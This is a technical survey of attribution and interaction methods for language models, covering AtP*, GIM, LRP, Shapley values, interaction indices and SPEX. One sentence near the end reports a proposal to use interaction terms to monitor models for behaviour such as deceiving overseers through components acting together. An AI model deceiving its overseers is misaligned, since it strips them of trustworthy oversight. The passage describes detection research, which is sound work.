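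For residual-stream states, which can form a complete cut, one step of the correction reduced the median error from 45.4% to 13.6% in Pythia-410M and from 42.1% to 14.2% in GPT-2 Small. For neurons patched after their activation function, the median error fell only from 4.3% to 4.0%, since their scores were already accurate.

Not every part needs to be corrected. On the name prompts in GPT-2 Small, correcting only the parts with a reliability score of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting them all, with 28% of the compute. A threshold of 0.3 saves more compute but leaves more error. In three other models, 7% to 19% of the parts met the 0.3 threshold, and correcting them lowered the median error by 10% to 30%.

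#### The cross terms

The correction uses only the diagonal blocks of the Hessian, so it omits the cross terms between parts. In the two-token example, the corrected scores sum to 1.0 and the true single-part effects sum to 1.13, while the joint effect is 0.675. Even if the correction recovered each single-part effect exactly, the whole interaction would remain in the residual.

However, Zhang and Wang say their code uses a batched calculation, which mixes in the interactions, as explained earlier. In the two-token example, that calculation would correct each score from 1 to 0 instead of 0.5.

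The compute figures also suggest that heads shared backward passes. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for either five second-order steps or ten points of integrated gradients. They call integrated gradients infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B, at about 25 days per task on one GPU, yet they report five-step results for the same model. It is therefore unclear whether the Llama results exclude interactions, as the formula does.

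### Learning the correction from measurements

Zhang and colleagues correct scores without taking more derivatives. On each prompt, they measure the effects of a limited number of parts by activation patching and use those effects directly. They adjust the score of every other part by adding a correction learned from earlier measurements.

Earlier measurements can help correct a part's score because its error tends to be similar across prompts for the same task. If a head's score was about 0.3 too low on earlier name prompts, adding 0.3 to its score on the next name prompt should bring it closer to the true effect. The method uses the earlier measurements to choose both the corrections and the parts most worth measuring.

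Measurements can reveal errors that derivatives at the expansion point miss, such as those from a ReLU that is flat there. But corrections based on these measurements may not work on a new task. They are also meant for the effects of single parts, so they don't account for interactions between parts.

### Recomputing attention weights

Other repairs target a particular cause of error. AtP* has one for queries and keys, whose scores can be far too small when attention is saturated. Instead of using the slope of the softmax, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights:

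1. Put the query or key from the comparison run into the attention calculation of the expansion run, and compute the new attention weights.
2. Subtract the old weights from the new ones.
3. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and add the products.

In the earlier example where the gap between two matches falls from 8 to −8, the attention weight falls by 0.999, but the ordinary slope predicts a fall of only 0.005. One second-order step predicts 0.048, and five steps predict 0.949. Recomputing the softmax gives the exact change, so only the effect of the weights on the output is still approximated.

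All the queries and keys together take less compute than two forward passes. A query affects only the weights at its own position, so combining all the comparison queries with the original keys covers every query in one attention calculation. A key affects the weights at many positions, and recomputing each softmax from scratch for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square. The saving is possible because changing one match by c has a simple effect on the softmax. It turns that position's weight w into

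w eᶜ / (1 − w + w eᶜ)

and multiplies all the other weights by a common factor.

This repair applies only to the scores of queries and keys. An earlier neuron that acts through a saturated attention head still gets its score from the ordinary gradient.

#### Dropping one layer at a time

The other correction in AtP*, called GradDrop, is for effects that nearly cancel. For each layer in turn, it sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero and recomputes all the scores. It then adds up the absolute values of each part's scores and divides the sum by the number of layers minus one.

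The earlier head with a direct effect of 1.00 on a logit has a score of 0.01 instead of 0.10 because the gradient overestimates the response of later layers. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole response comes from one of them. Dropping that layer gives a score of 1.00, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other ten gives 0.01. The total is 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10.

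The agreement with the true effect is a coincidence, since a perfect gradient would give (1.00 + 10 × 0.10)/11 = 0.18. GradDrop stops a part vanishing from the ranking, but it doesn't estimate the size of the part's effect. Its scores also can't form a split, because it uses absolute values.

GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many when intermediate results are reused. Kramár and colleagues recommend both repairs for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the attention repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons, because averaging reduces the effect of cancellation, which tends to depend on the prompt.

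Zhang and Wang report that AtP* lowered the median error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. They had no official code, so they wrote their own version. As they describe it, it linearises the softmax, whereas Kramár and colleagues recompute it. It also suppresses gradients according to whether a component's activation changes region, whereas the original suppresses them layer by layer. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the original repairs.

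### Changing the backward pass

Edin and colleagues aim at joint effects. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), runs the model normally but changes three steps of the backward pass:

- It treats the scale in each normalisation as a constant.
- It divides the gradient by 2 where the model multiplies a query by a key, an attention weight by a value, or the two numbers in a gated neuron.
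- It divides all the matches by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the attention weights before taking the slopes of the softmax.

The rest of the calculation is the same as in attribution patching, so GIM takes about as much compute.

In the earlier example of normalisation with two heads, freezing the scale gives each head a score of 0.3. These scores add up to the joint effect of 0.6, while the ordinary scores add up to 0.384. But the frozen score overstates the effect of removing one head alone, which is 0.249.

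GIM halves the gradient at each product of two factors, which removes the doubled score that arises when both factors fall to zero together. But if a part changes only one factor, the ordinary score needs no correction. Suppose an attention weight stays at 0.9 while the value's effect falls from 5 to 0. The output falls by 4.5, as the gradient predicts, but GIM predicts 2.25. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which can arise when one component's output feeds into the query much more than into the key.

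The higher temperature partly corrects the scores of redundant positions. In the earlier example with matches of 5, 5 and 0, lowering either of the first two by 10 has a score of −0.017. At a temperature of 2, the attention weights used for the gradient change from 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003 to 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. Each score becomes about −0.19, or half that if one also divides by the temperature, as the chain rule requires. The effect of lowering both matches is −0.983, so the two scores now add up to more of it than before, but still less than half.

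Edin and colleagues chose these changes partly by experiment, and tested them by removing one at a time. They scored the words of a text and measured comprehensiveness, which is roughly how much deleting the highest-scoring words lowers the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness averaged 0.67 for the full method across their 30 combinations of model and dataset. It was 0.36 without the division at products, 0.55 without the frozen normalisation and 0.66 without the higher temperature. The higher temperature, their new remedy for redundant attention, contributed the least in this test. They didn't repeat the test on circuits because of the compute required.

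### Propagation rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also goes backwards through the network, but it starts from the output's value instead of its slope. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that each layer divides the amount it receives among its inputs, keeping the total the same, by a rule that depends on the type of layer. A linear layer divides the amount in proportion to each input's contribution, and an activation function passes the whole amount to its only input.

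LRP can be implemented as gradient times input with modified slopes (*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, 2026), so it needs only one backward pass. For an activation function f, the rule replaces the slope f′(x) with f(x)/x. For Swish, this is the same as treating the sigmoid as a constant in the backward pass.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds rules for attention. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out these rules. When the model multiplies two quantities, each gets half of the amount. This is the same correction as GIM's division by 2. For the softmax, a match z with weight w gets

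z × (R − w × total R),

where R is the amount that its attention weight received and the total runs over all the weights. If we write R as the weight times a slope, this is just the match multiplied by the ordinary gradient of the softmax. AttnLRP therefore still gives low scores to matches when attention is saturated or redundant.

In *RelP* (2025), Rezaei Jafari and colleagues apply propagation rules to attribution patching. They keep the displacement between two prompts but replace the ordinary gradient with one modified by these rules. They measured how well both kinds of score correlate with activation patching on 100 name prompts in each of eight models. The improvement was clearest for residual-stream states and feed-forward outputs, which are among the parts where ordinary scores do worst. Correlation doesn't show that the scores have the right size.

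#### Equivalent networks with different scores

You et al. object that these rules can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Their example is the product x₁x₂x₃, which equals 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4.

| Order of multiplication | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first network, x₃ gets half of 24, and x₁ and x₂ share the other half. In the second, x₁ gets half. Setting any one input to zero makes the output zero in both networks, so the inputs are equally important when tested separately. Integrated gradients from zero gives each input 8 in both networks.

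You et al. also trained two small attention networks without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, differing only in the order of multiplication, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores in both networks, but these scores poorly predicted the effect of deleting single pixels, with a correlation of −0.37. A method can therefore score equivalent networks consistently without being accurate.

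In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and prevents this regrouping, so the objection doesn't show how large the problem is in ordinary attention. It does show that dividing an interaction equally, as GIM also does, is a convention, and that the result can depend on details that don't affect the output.

The softmax rule causes a separate problem. You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older version that freezes the attention weights, in a BERT model that classifies film reviews. For short texts, the correlation between a word's score and the effect of deleting that word was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. For long reviews, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26. Freezing the weights helped most in the middle and later layers. However, when the researchers deleted many words in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP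 on the short texts.

### Why tests of GIM disagree

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, tests whether high-scoring connections form a working circuit. It keeps the highest-scoring connections and replaces the values of all the others with their values from a second prompt. CPR, one of its two main measures, combines how much of the full model's performance remains in circuits of different sizes. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful connections may favour the right answer more than the full model does.

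GIM had an average CPR of 2.13. The next best gradient method, a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, had 1.56, and plain edge attribution patching had 0.93. On the benchmark's other measure, which ranks connections by absolute value, GIM did only about as well as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's main advantage is telling helpful connections from harmful ones.

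Zhang and Wang found the opposite for single attention heads. GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On name prompts, its error was 54.7% in GPT-2 Small and 30.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 18.1% and 19.8% without correction. GIM also found fewer of the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons.

The methods have different aims, and the OR function shows why this matters. When both inputs are present, removing either one changes nothing, so a score for single-part effects should be 0 for both. But a circuit that leaves out both inputs fails, so a method for building circuits needs to give them high scores. Those scores would count as errors in a test that removes one part at a time.

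Exact measurements of single connections support this explanation. The table shows CPR for several methods. The second-order results come from Zhang and Wang and the rest from Edin and colleagues, but both papers used the benchmark's public test set and reported nearly the same scores on these tasks for the baselines they share.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
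| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Five second-order steps | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, joint path | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the exact single-part effects produced much worse circuits than GIM, and worse circuits than even the second-order estimates meant to approximate those effects. A higher CPR is therefore not evidence that a method estimates single-part effects more accurately. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effects did slightly better than GIM, so accounting for interactions doesn't always help.

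The difference in aims may not explain all of GIM's errors on single heads. In a separate test on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But on factual prompts in the same model, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 68.7% to 75.1%. GIM also assumes that any change to a part affects all the interacting matches at once, an assumption that Edin and colleagues call naive.

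Neither test checks whether the scores add up to the total change, and GIM's fixed rules don't guarantee that they do. When they must, the method to use is integrated gradients along a joint path, with parts that form a complete cut. But scores that add up correctly aren't necessarily useful individually. When Edin and colleagues scored the words of reading-comprehension questions in Llama-3.2-1B, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.20, compared with 0.66 for AttnLRP and 0.69 for GIM.

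## Sharing out or reporting interactions

The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" is positive, although "never" and "fails" both tend to make a review sound negative. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this sentence to show what single-word scores can miss. Suppose a film-review classifier outputs the log-odds of a positive reading, which is a logit difference. The table gives invented values for this output when we mask "never", "fails" or both.

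| Words present | Log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 |
| "never" only | −2 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| Both | 3 |

The interaction is 3 − (−2) − (−2) + 0 = 7, and an explanation with one score per word has to include it in those scores. If we score each word by the effect of removing it from the full sentence, both words get 5, because removing either one lowers the log-odds from 3 to −2. These scores sum to 10, although the two words together raise the log-odds by only 3, because each score includes the whole interaction.

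Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this double counting. A word's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, over all possible orders of adding the words. Adding "never" changes the log-odds by −2 if it comes first and by +5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The same is true of "fails", and the two values sum to 3.

Neither list shows that each word alone makes the reading more negative. Kang and colleagues found the same problem in their example, where methods that give each word one score marked both "never" and "fails" as positive.

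The alternative is to report the interaction as a separate term, which gives −2 for "never", −2 for "fails" and +7 for the pair. This works well for two words, but a prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and far more sets of three or four.

### Rules for sharing an interaction

Many attribution methods start from the same terms and differ in how they share them out. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) show this in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* by expanding the output around a baseline, whose values stand for "absent". They group the Taylor terms by the parts they involve. The terms that involve only part i add up to its independent effect, which equals its single-part effect. The terms that involve exactly the parts in a set S add up to what we call the pure interaction of S. For a pair, this is the interaction as defined earlier. For a larger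 set, it leaves out the interactions of the smaller sets inside it.

The total change is the sum of all independent effects and pure interactions. Deng and colleagues prove that a pure interaction equals the Harsanyi dividend, a game-theoretic quantity computable from measured outputs without derivatives. For three parts, the dividend is their joint effect minus the three single-part effects and the three pair interactions.

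The methods then divide these terms as follows:

- Removing a part from the full input gives it its independent effect plus the whole of every pure interaction it belongs to.
- The Shapley value gives it its independent effect plus an equal share of each of those interactions.
- Integrated gradients along a joint path gives it its independent effect plus a share of each Taylor term in proportion to the exponents. For the term xy², x gets one third and y gets two thirds.
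- A first-order score from the baseline contains only the linear term of its independent effect.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the first two rules with a model that recognises a study room by computing 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three objects present, the output is 5. Under removal, the book scores 5 and the desk and lamp score 2 each, for a total of 9. The Shapley values are 3.67 for the book and 0.67 each for the desk and lamp, which sum to 5.

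Each rule gives a different result for the function x + xy², which *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses to compare several methods. When x and y both go from 0 to 1, the output rises by 2.

| Method | Score of x | Score of y | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order score from (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Removal from (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
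| Gradient times input at (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Gradient times input uses the gradient at the input, so its scores can include more than independent effects. Deng and colleagues describe the method as using only an independent effect, which would be true if it took the gradient at the baseline. In the table, y has no independent effect but still gets a score of 2.

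They propose three principles for a fair division. An independent effect should go entirely to its own part, an interaction should go only to the parts involved in it, and the shares should add up to the whole interaction. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy all three, while removal violates the third. Deng and colleagues had earlier tested methods on image classifiers against a related set of principles, which also covered approximation error and the choice of baseline. They reported that methods performed better the more of these principles they followed.

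The principles don't determine how large each share should be. Giving x the whole of xy² would satisfy them too, with scores of 2 and 0. Integrated gradients gives y the larger share because y is squared, but squaring makes no difference when y is 0 or 1. The larger share therefore comes from the function's behavior at intermediate values, which neither original input contains. Shapley values depend only on inputs in which each part is fully present or fully absent. Computing them exactly for 20 parts takes about a million runs, one for each subset, so in practice researchers estimate them from a sample.

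### What scores that add up can't reveal

We call a method complete if its scores always sum to the total change, and linear if its scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each function. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove limits on what we can learn from such methods.

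Take the function F = ax + by + cxy, with both parts moving from 0 to 1. The single-part effect of x is a. Suppose that a complete and linear method gives the term ax to x, the term by to y, and a fraction w of the interaction c to x. The score of x is then

a + wc.

Completeness requires the fractions for x and y to sum to 1, so at least one of them, say x's fraction w, is nonzero. Then for any score r and any single-part effect a, setting the interaction to c = (r − a)/w gives a function with exactly that score and that effect. With equal shares, a score of 1.5 fits a single-part effect of −2 with an interaction of 7, as in the "never fails" example. It also fits an effect of 1.5 with no interaction, and an effect of 10 with an interaction of −17.

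Without further information, we therefore can't tell from the score even the sign of what the part does alone. This argument assumes that the model could be any of these functions. If we know that the interactions are small, the score is a good guide to the single-part effect. First-order scores from (0, 0) avoid the problem for this function because they set both fractions to zero, but this also makes them incomplete. Running the model once with only x present shows directly what x does alone.

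Baniecki and colleagues cite the impossibility theorems as a reason for scepticism about some attribution methods, but still consider such methods crucial for analysing large vision models. Their defence concerns usefulness and does not refute the theorems. Scores can be useful for some tasks even if we can't use them to answer every question about a model.

### An exact chain that depends on the order

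Log-probabilities have an exact additive split that needs no gradients. Suppose that tokens a and b, in that order, come before a target token t. Then

log p(t | a, b) = log p(t) + [log p(t | b) − log p(t)] + [log p(t | a, b) − log p(t | b)].

Each bracket is a pointwise mutual information, the change in the target's log-probability when we learn one more token. The first bracket belongs to b and the second to a. A longer text has one bracket per token, ordered from the nearest to the farthest. The intermediate log-probabilities cancel, so the sum is exact.

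Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, derive this chain and call it the unique additive split into such terms, but it is unique only for a fixed order of the tokens. Suppose that the target has a probability of 0.1 without context and 0.4 after *a*, after *b*, or after both. Starting with *b* gives *b* a score of log 4 = 1.39 and leaves 0 for *a*, and starting with *a* swaps the scores. Both chains are exact, but they assign the whole increase to different tokens. Averaging over the two orders gives each token 0.69, which is its Shapley value if an absent token is treated as unknown.

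The nearest-first order has a practical advantage for language models because cutting tokens off the front of a text leaves an ordinary continuous passage, whereas most other orders leave gaps. However, this order gives the nearest token all the credit for whatever it shares with earlier tokens.

A good prediction of the total can also hide a poor prediction of one term. Wang and colleagues used word statistics from Wikipedia text to compute the first few terms of the chain, then tested how well a linear function of Pythia-1B's internal states could predict them. The R² was 0.764 for the log-probability of a token given the two before it, but only 0.179 for the part contributed by the farther of those two tokens alone. Most of the success in predicting the total came from how common the token is and from the token immediately before it.

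### Reporting pairs

The cross terms of the Hessian, dᵢᵀ Hᵢⱼ dⱼ, estimate pair interactions directly. A Hessian-vector product that displaces only part j lets us compute this term for j paired with every other part, so about 100 products cover all 4,950 pairs in a 100-token prompt. With 1,000 tokens, we need ten times as many products but get 499,500 pairs, and reading the list becomes harder than computing it. Using a logit difference as the output makes the list easier to interpret, because it leaves out the covariance term from the output softmax.

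Like first-order scores, these estimates describe only the neighbourhood of the expansion point. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND, with an interaction of 1. But it is flat around (0, 0), so its Hessian there is zero. Baniecki and colleagues point out that Hessian-based interaction scores vanish in standard ReLU networks generally.

#### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced in 2021, use more than one point by applying integrated gradients twice. The first application gives each part a score. The second treats that score as a function of the input and divides it among all the parts, including the one it belongs to.

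The results add up to the total change, but they don't separate interactions from independent effects. For x + xy², integrated gradients gives x the score x + xy²/3. Applying it again to this score assigns x + xy²/9 to x and 2xy²/9 to y. The table below shows all the scores when x and y both go from 0 to 1.

| Term | Integrated Hessians | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x alone | 1.11 | 1 |
| y alone | 0.44 | 0 |
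| x and y together | 0.44 | 1 |

More than half of the interaction is counted in the terms for single parts, so y appears to have an effect of its own. This happens because the second application moves both parts along the path together.

#### Shapley interaction indices

A pair's interaction may depend on which other parts are present. Shapley interaction indices average over these possibilities. For each set S of other parts, they measure

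F(S with i and j) − F(S with i) − F(S with j) + F(S),

and take a weighted average over all the sets. There are several versions with different weights. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps each part's single-part effect as a separate term and chooses its weights so that these effects and the pair terms sum to the total change.

With three parts, this index weights a pair's interaction by 2/3 when the third part is absent and by 1/3 when it is present. For the function xyz, x and y interact only when z is present, so their index is 1/3. The other two pairs also get 1/3, and the three terms sum to the true change of 1. A reader would see three modest pair interactions, although the function has a single interaction of all three parts. An index that stops at pairs still shares out this three-way interaction, but among pairs instead of single parts.

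Interaction indices can also cover larger sets of features, but the existing methods list every set up to a chosen size. Kang and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks for these methods have at most 20 features.

### Interactions relative to typical data

The size of an interaction also depends on the baseline. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, replace a single baseline with random values from a dataset. They first take the average output, then measure how far knowing each input shifts that average. The interaction is whatever remains. For two inputs with values x₀ and y₀, it is

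F(x₀, y₀) − (average of F over the data) − (shift from x₀) − (shift from y₀),

where each shift is measured by drawing the two inputs independently. They call this term a generalised Wick product. For the function xy, it equals

(x₀ − mean of x)(y₀ − mean of y) − covariance of x and y,

so it measures how far x₀ and y₀ go together beyond what is usual in the data.

Suppose that "never" and "fails" each appear in half of the texts, independently of each other. The average log-odds is (0 − 2 − 2 + 3)/4 = −0.25. Knowing that "never" is present raises the average by 0.75, to 0.5, and knowing that "fails" is present does the same. The interaction is 3 + 0.25 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 1.75, instead of 7.

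Now suppose that each word still appears in half of the texts, but the two always appear together. The average over real texts rises to 1.5, while the shifts stay at 0.75 because they still come from independent draws. The interaction is 3 − 1.5 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The model still computes the same function, but finding the two words together is no longer unusual. A zero interaction in this decomposition therefore doesn't mean that the model treats the inputs separately.

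A related quantity, the generalised cumulant product, describes the whole dataset instead of one input. It is the average output on real data minus the average output when we draw each input variable independently. For the function xy, it is the covariance of x and y. In the example with inseparable words, it is 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so it does reveal an interaction.

MacLeod and colleagues hope to use such terms to monitor models, though they did not test this. If researchers have checked a model's behaviour on one set of inputs, a new interaction on later inputs could be a sign that the model is doing something different, such as deceiving its overseers through several components acting together. Single scores might change only slightly in such a case.

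### Paths through the layers

We can also split the computation by layer. In a residual network with two blocks, for example, the embedding supplies a and the first block adds b. The second block computes a nonlinear function g(a + b), which doesn't separate into a term for a and a term for b.

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separates g(a + b) approximately by expanding g around a and around b and taking a weighted average of the two expansions. (A jet is a Taylor polynomial treated as a function of its expansion point.) The simplest version, of order zero, replaces g(a + b) with a weighted sum of g(a) and g(b). Repeating this at every block divides a network with L blocks into 2ᴸ paths, each of which passes through some blocks and skips the others. The remainder is whatever the paths don't account for, and it can be computed by subtraction.

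For example, if g squares its input and a = b = 1, the block's output is 4. With equal weights, the two paths contribute 0.5 each and the remainder is 3. The interaction 2ab accounts for 2 of this, and the other 1 arises because each path contributes only half of its square.

Chen and colleagues warn that the remainder generally doesn't vanish as the order increases, because the expansion points stay a fixed distance from the actual input to the block. They regard the method as a way to rewrite the computation, not as an arbitrarily accurate approximation. One can choose the weights to make the remainder small, and in their experiments the summed paths often pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's logits. The sum and the logits can still differ in size, so an additive explanation should report the remainder.

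This approach has the advantage of needing no prompts. The paths are functions of the tokens, so Chen and colleagues can evaluate the short paths on every token in the vocabulary and see which words a model tends to associate. The logit lens is the special case with a single expansion point and order zero.

### Finding a few interactions in a long text

A 100-word text has about 79 million sets of up to five words. SPEX avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. It treats the model as a black box, masks many random-looking combinations of words, and fits a function to the outputs.

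For classification, the output is a logit. For generated text, Kang and colleagues use the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer and measure how it changes when they mask parts of the prompt.

#### The Fourier model

The fitted function is a Fourier series for inputs that are either present or absent. Give each word a sign of +1 if it is present and −1 if we mask it. Any function of two words can then be written as a constant, a multiple of each sign, and a multiple of their product. For "never fails", this is

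log-odds = −0.25 + 0.75 × never + 0.75 × fails + 1.75 × never × fails.

Kang and colleagues use the opposite signs, which changes the signs of some coefficients but not the function. A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible coefficients, and SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero.

The coefficients of 0.75 are positive because they reflect each word's average effect when the other word is present half of the time. Reporting them without conversion would again make both words look positive. To recover the −2, −2 and +7, we must evaluate the fitted function with neither word, each word alone, and both words present. Kang and colleagues prefer to fit the Fourier form because small errors in the outputs stay small in its coefficients, whereas they can grow in a direct fit of the pure interactions. We can convert the Fourier coefficients to pure interactions afterwards.

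#### Choosing the masks

SPEX finds the large coefficients as follows:

1. It runs the model on a group of 256 masks with a special structure. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and each sum combines the coefficients of many different interactions. Since few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats this with shifted masks. A shift changes the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words the interaction contains. The pattern of signs over several shifts therefore identifies the words.
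3. It takes the shifts from an error-correcting code of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels. It can then identify an interaction even if some of the signs are wrong.
4. It uses the interactions found so far to untangle the remaining sums, and repeats until it finds no more.

Kang and colleagues use three groups of masks and about 5 log n shifts, which takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log n runs. With logarithms to base 2, this is about 25,000 runs for 100 words and 38,000 for 1,000. The number of runs grows slowly with the length of the text, but it is large even for short texts.

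#### How well the fitted function predicts the model

The main tests used film reviews, questions about several Wikipedia articles, and questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. Each text was split into words or sentences, and the longest had about 1,000 of these inputs. Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness, the R² between the fitted function and the model's outputs on 10,000 new random masks per text. On long texts, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than additive methods such as LIME, which fits a linear model, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. On short texts, it roughly matched methods that list every interaction.

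This measure gives little information about the effect of small changes to the original text. Each random mask removes about half of the words, so nearly all masks of a 256-word review keep between 100 and 156 of them. A function can accurately predict the model's output on these heavily masked reviews and still be wrong about the effect of deleting one word from the full review. Kang and colleagues therefore also removed the words that each method considered most influential from the full text. On long inputs, removing the words chosen by SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by additive methods.

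In one question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In a modified trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", but *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing them with synonyms had little effect. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four brought the failure rate close to zero. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the interaction predicted the result of an edit that the single scores didn't.

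Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse, and that it may still need too many runs of the model when each run takes a lot of compute.

### Using nested interactions to save runs

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of runs by about a factor of ten by also assuming that large interactions tend to be nested. If a set of three words has a large Fourier coefficient, the pairs inside it usually do too.

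To test this, they took 20 examples from a review task and an image-captioning task and fitted each with SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one word at a time from its set and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. This was true more than 80% of the time on average.

We would expect nested coefficients from a model that responds to whole phrases, so nesting in this sense doesn't mean that the words matter separately. For an AND of two words, the constant, both single-word coefficients and the pair coefficient all have size 1/4. An AND of five words has 32 coefficients of equal size, one for every subset, although no word has any effect without the other four.

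ProxySPEX exploits the nesting in four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks of the text.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are sums of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. A tree finds a nested interaction easily, because it can split on one word first and then on another within each branch.
3. Convert the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks.
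4. Refit these coefficients to the model's outputs if that improves the predictions on held-out masks.

The trees could struggle with a function that breaks the assumption. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. Each word alone has no average effect under random masks, so an algorithm that chooses the best first split has no basis for choosing either one.

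Butler and colleagues used 2 to 8 times n log₂ n masks, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. The upper end is about 37,000 for a 512-word text, so even this method can require many runs. Their inputs were reviews and paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, question-answering texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words.

The additive baseline was LASSO, a linear fit that sets most coefficients to zero. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average, and its advantage grew with the number of masks because LASSO stopped improving. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the highest numbers of masks in this range.

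The same method works for a model's internal parts if one removes attention heads instead of words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions, Butler and colleagues found that interactions between heads of the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Accounting for interactions also let them remove more heads than LASSO did. An additive split over heads may therefore be more accurate for early layers than for late ones, at least on this kind of task.

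### How one token changes another's score

Baniecki and colleagues report interactions in a form close to ordinary attribution scores. Their framework, the Metagame, takes any attribution method and measures how much the presence of token j changes the score of token i. With two tokens, this change is the score of i when both are present minus its score when i is present alone.

In the "never fails" example, the Shapley value of "never" is 1.5 with both words present and −2 without "fails". The explanation would therefore show that "never" contributes −2 by itself and that "fails" adds 3.5 to its score. A reader could not see from the score of 1.5 alone that "never" is negative by itself. The numbers are the same for "fails" when "never" is added, and the two changes of 3.5 sum to the interaction of 7.

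With more tokens, the method keeps token i present, masks different subsets of the other tokens, and uses Shapley values to divide the change in i's score among those other tokens. The results always sum to i's original score. If that score is a Shapley value, the influence of j on i plus the influence of i on j equals the Shapley–Taylor index for the pair.

For other attribution methods, the two directions can differ. In x + xy², with x and y both at 1, integrated gradients gives y an influence of 1/3 on the score of x, and x an influence of 2/3 on the score of y. Gradient times input gives 1 and 2, and Shapley values give 1/2 in both directions. The function is the same each time, so a difference between the two directions reflects how the method divides the interaction and isn't evidence that information flows from one token to the other inside the model.

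The framework also reproduces the faults of the scores it explains. For this function, the gradient-times-input scores sum to 4 instead of 2, and so does the framework's decomposition of them.

Baniecki and colleagues applied the method to AttnLRP scores in the language model Gemma 3. For a recipe request, it picked out pairs such as "honey" and "butter". For a medical prompt, it showed that "embolism" increased the score of "pulmonary". They describe these language results as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say a rigorous comparison would require tests of faithfulness.

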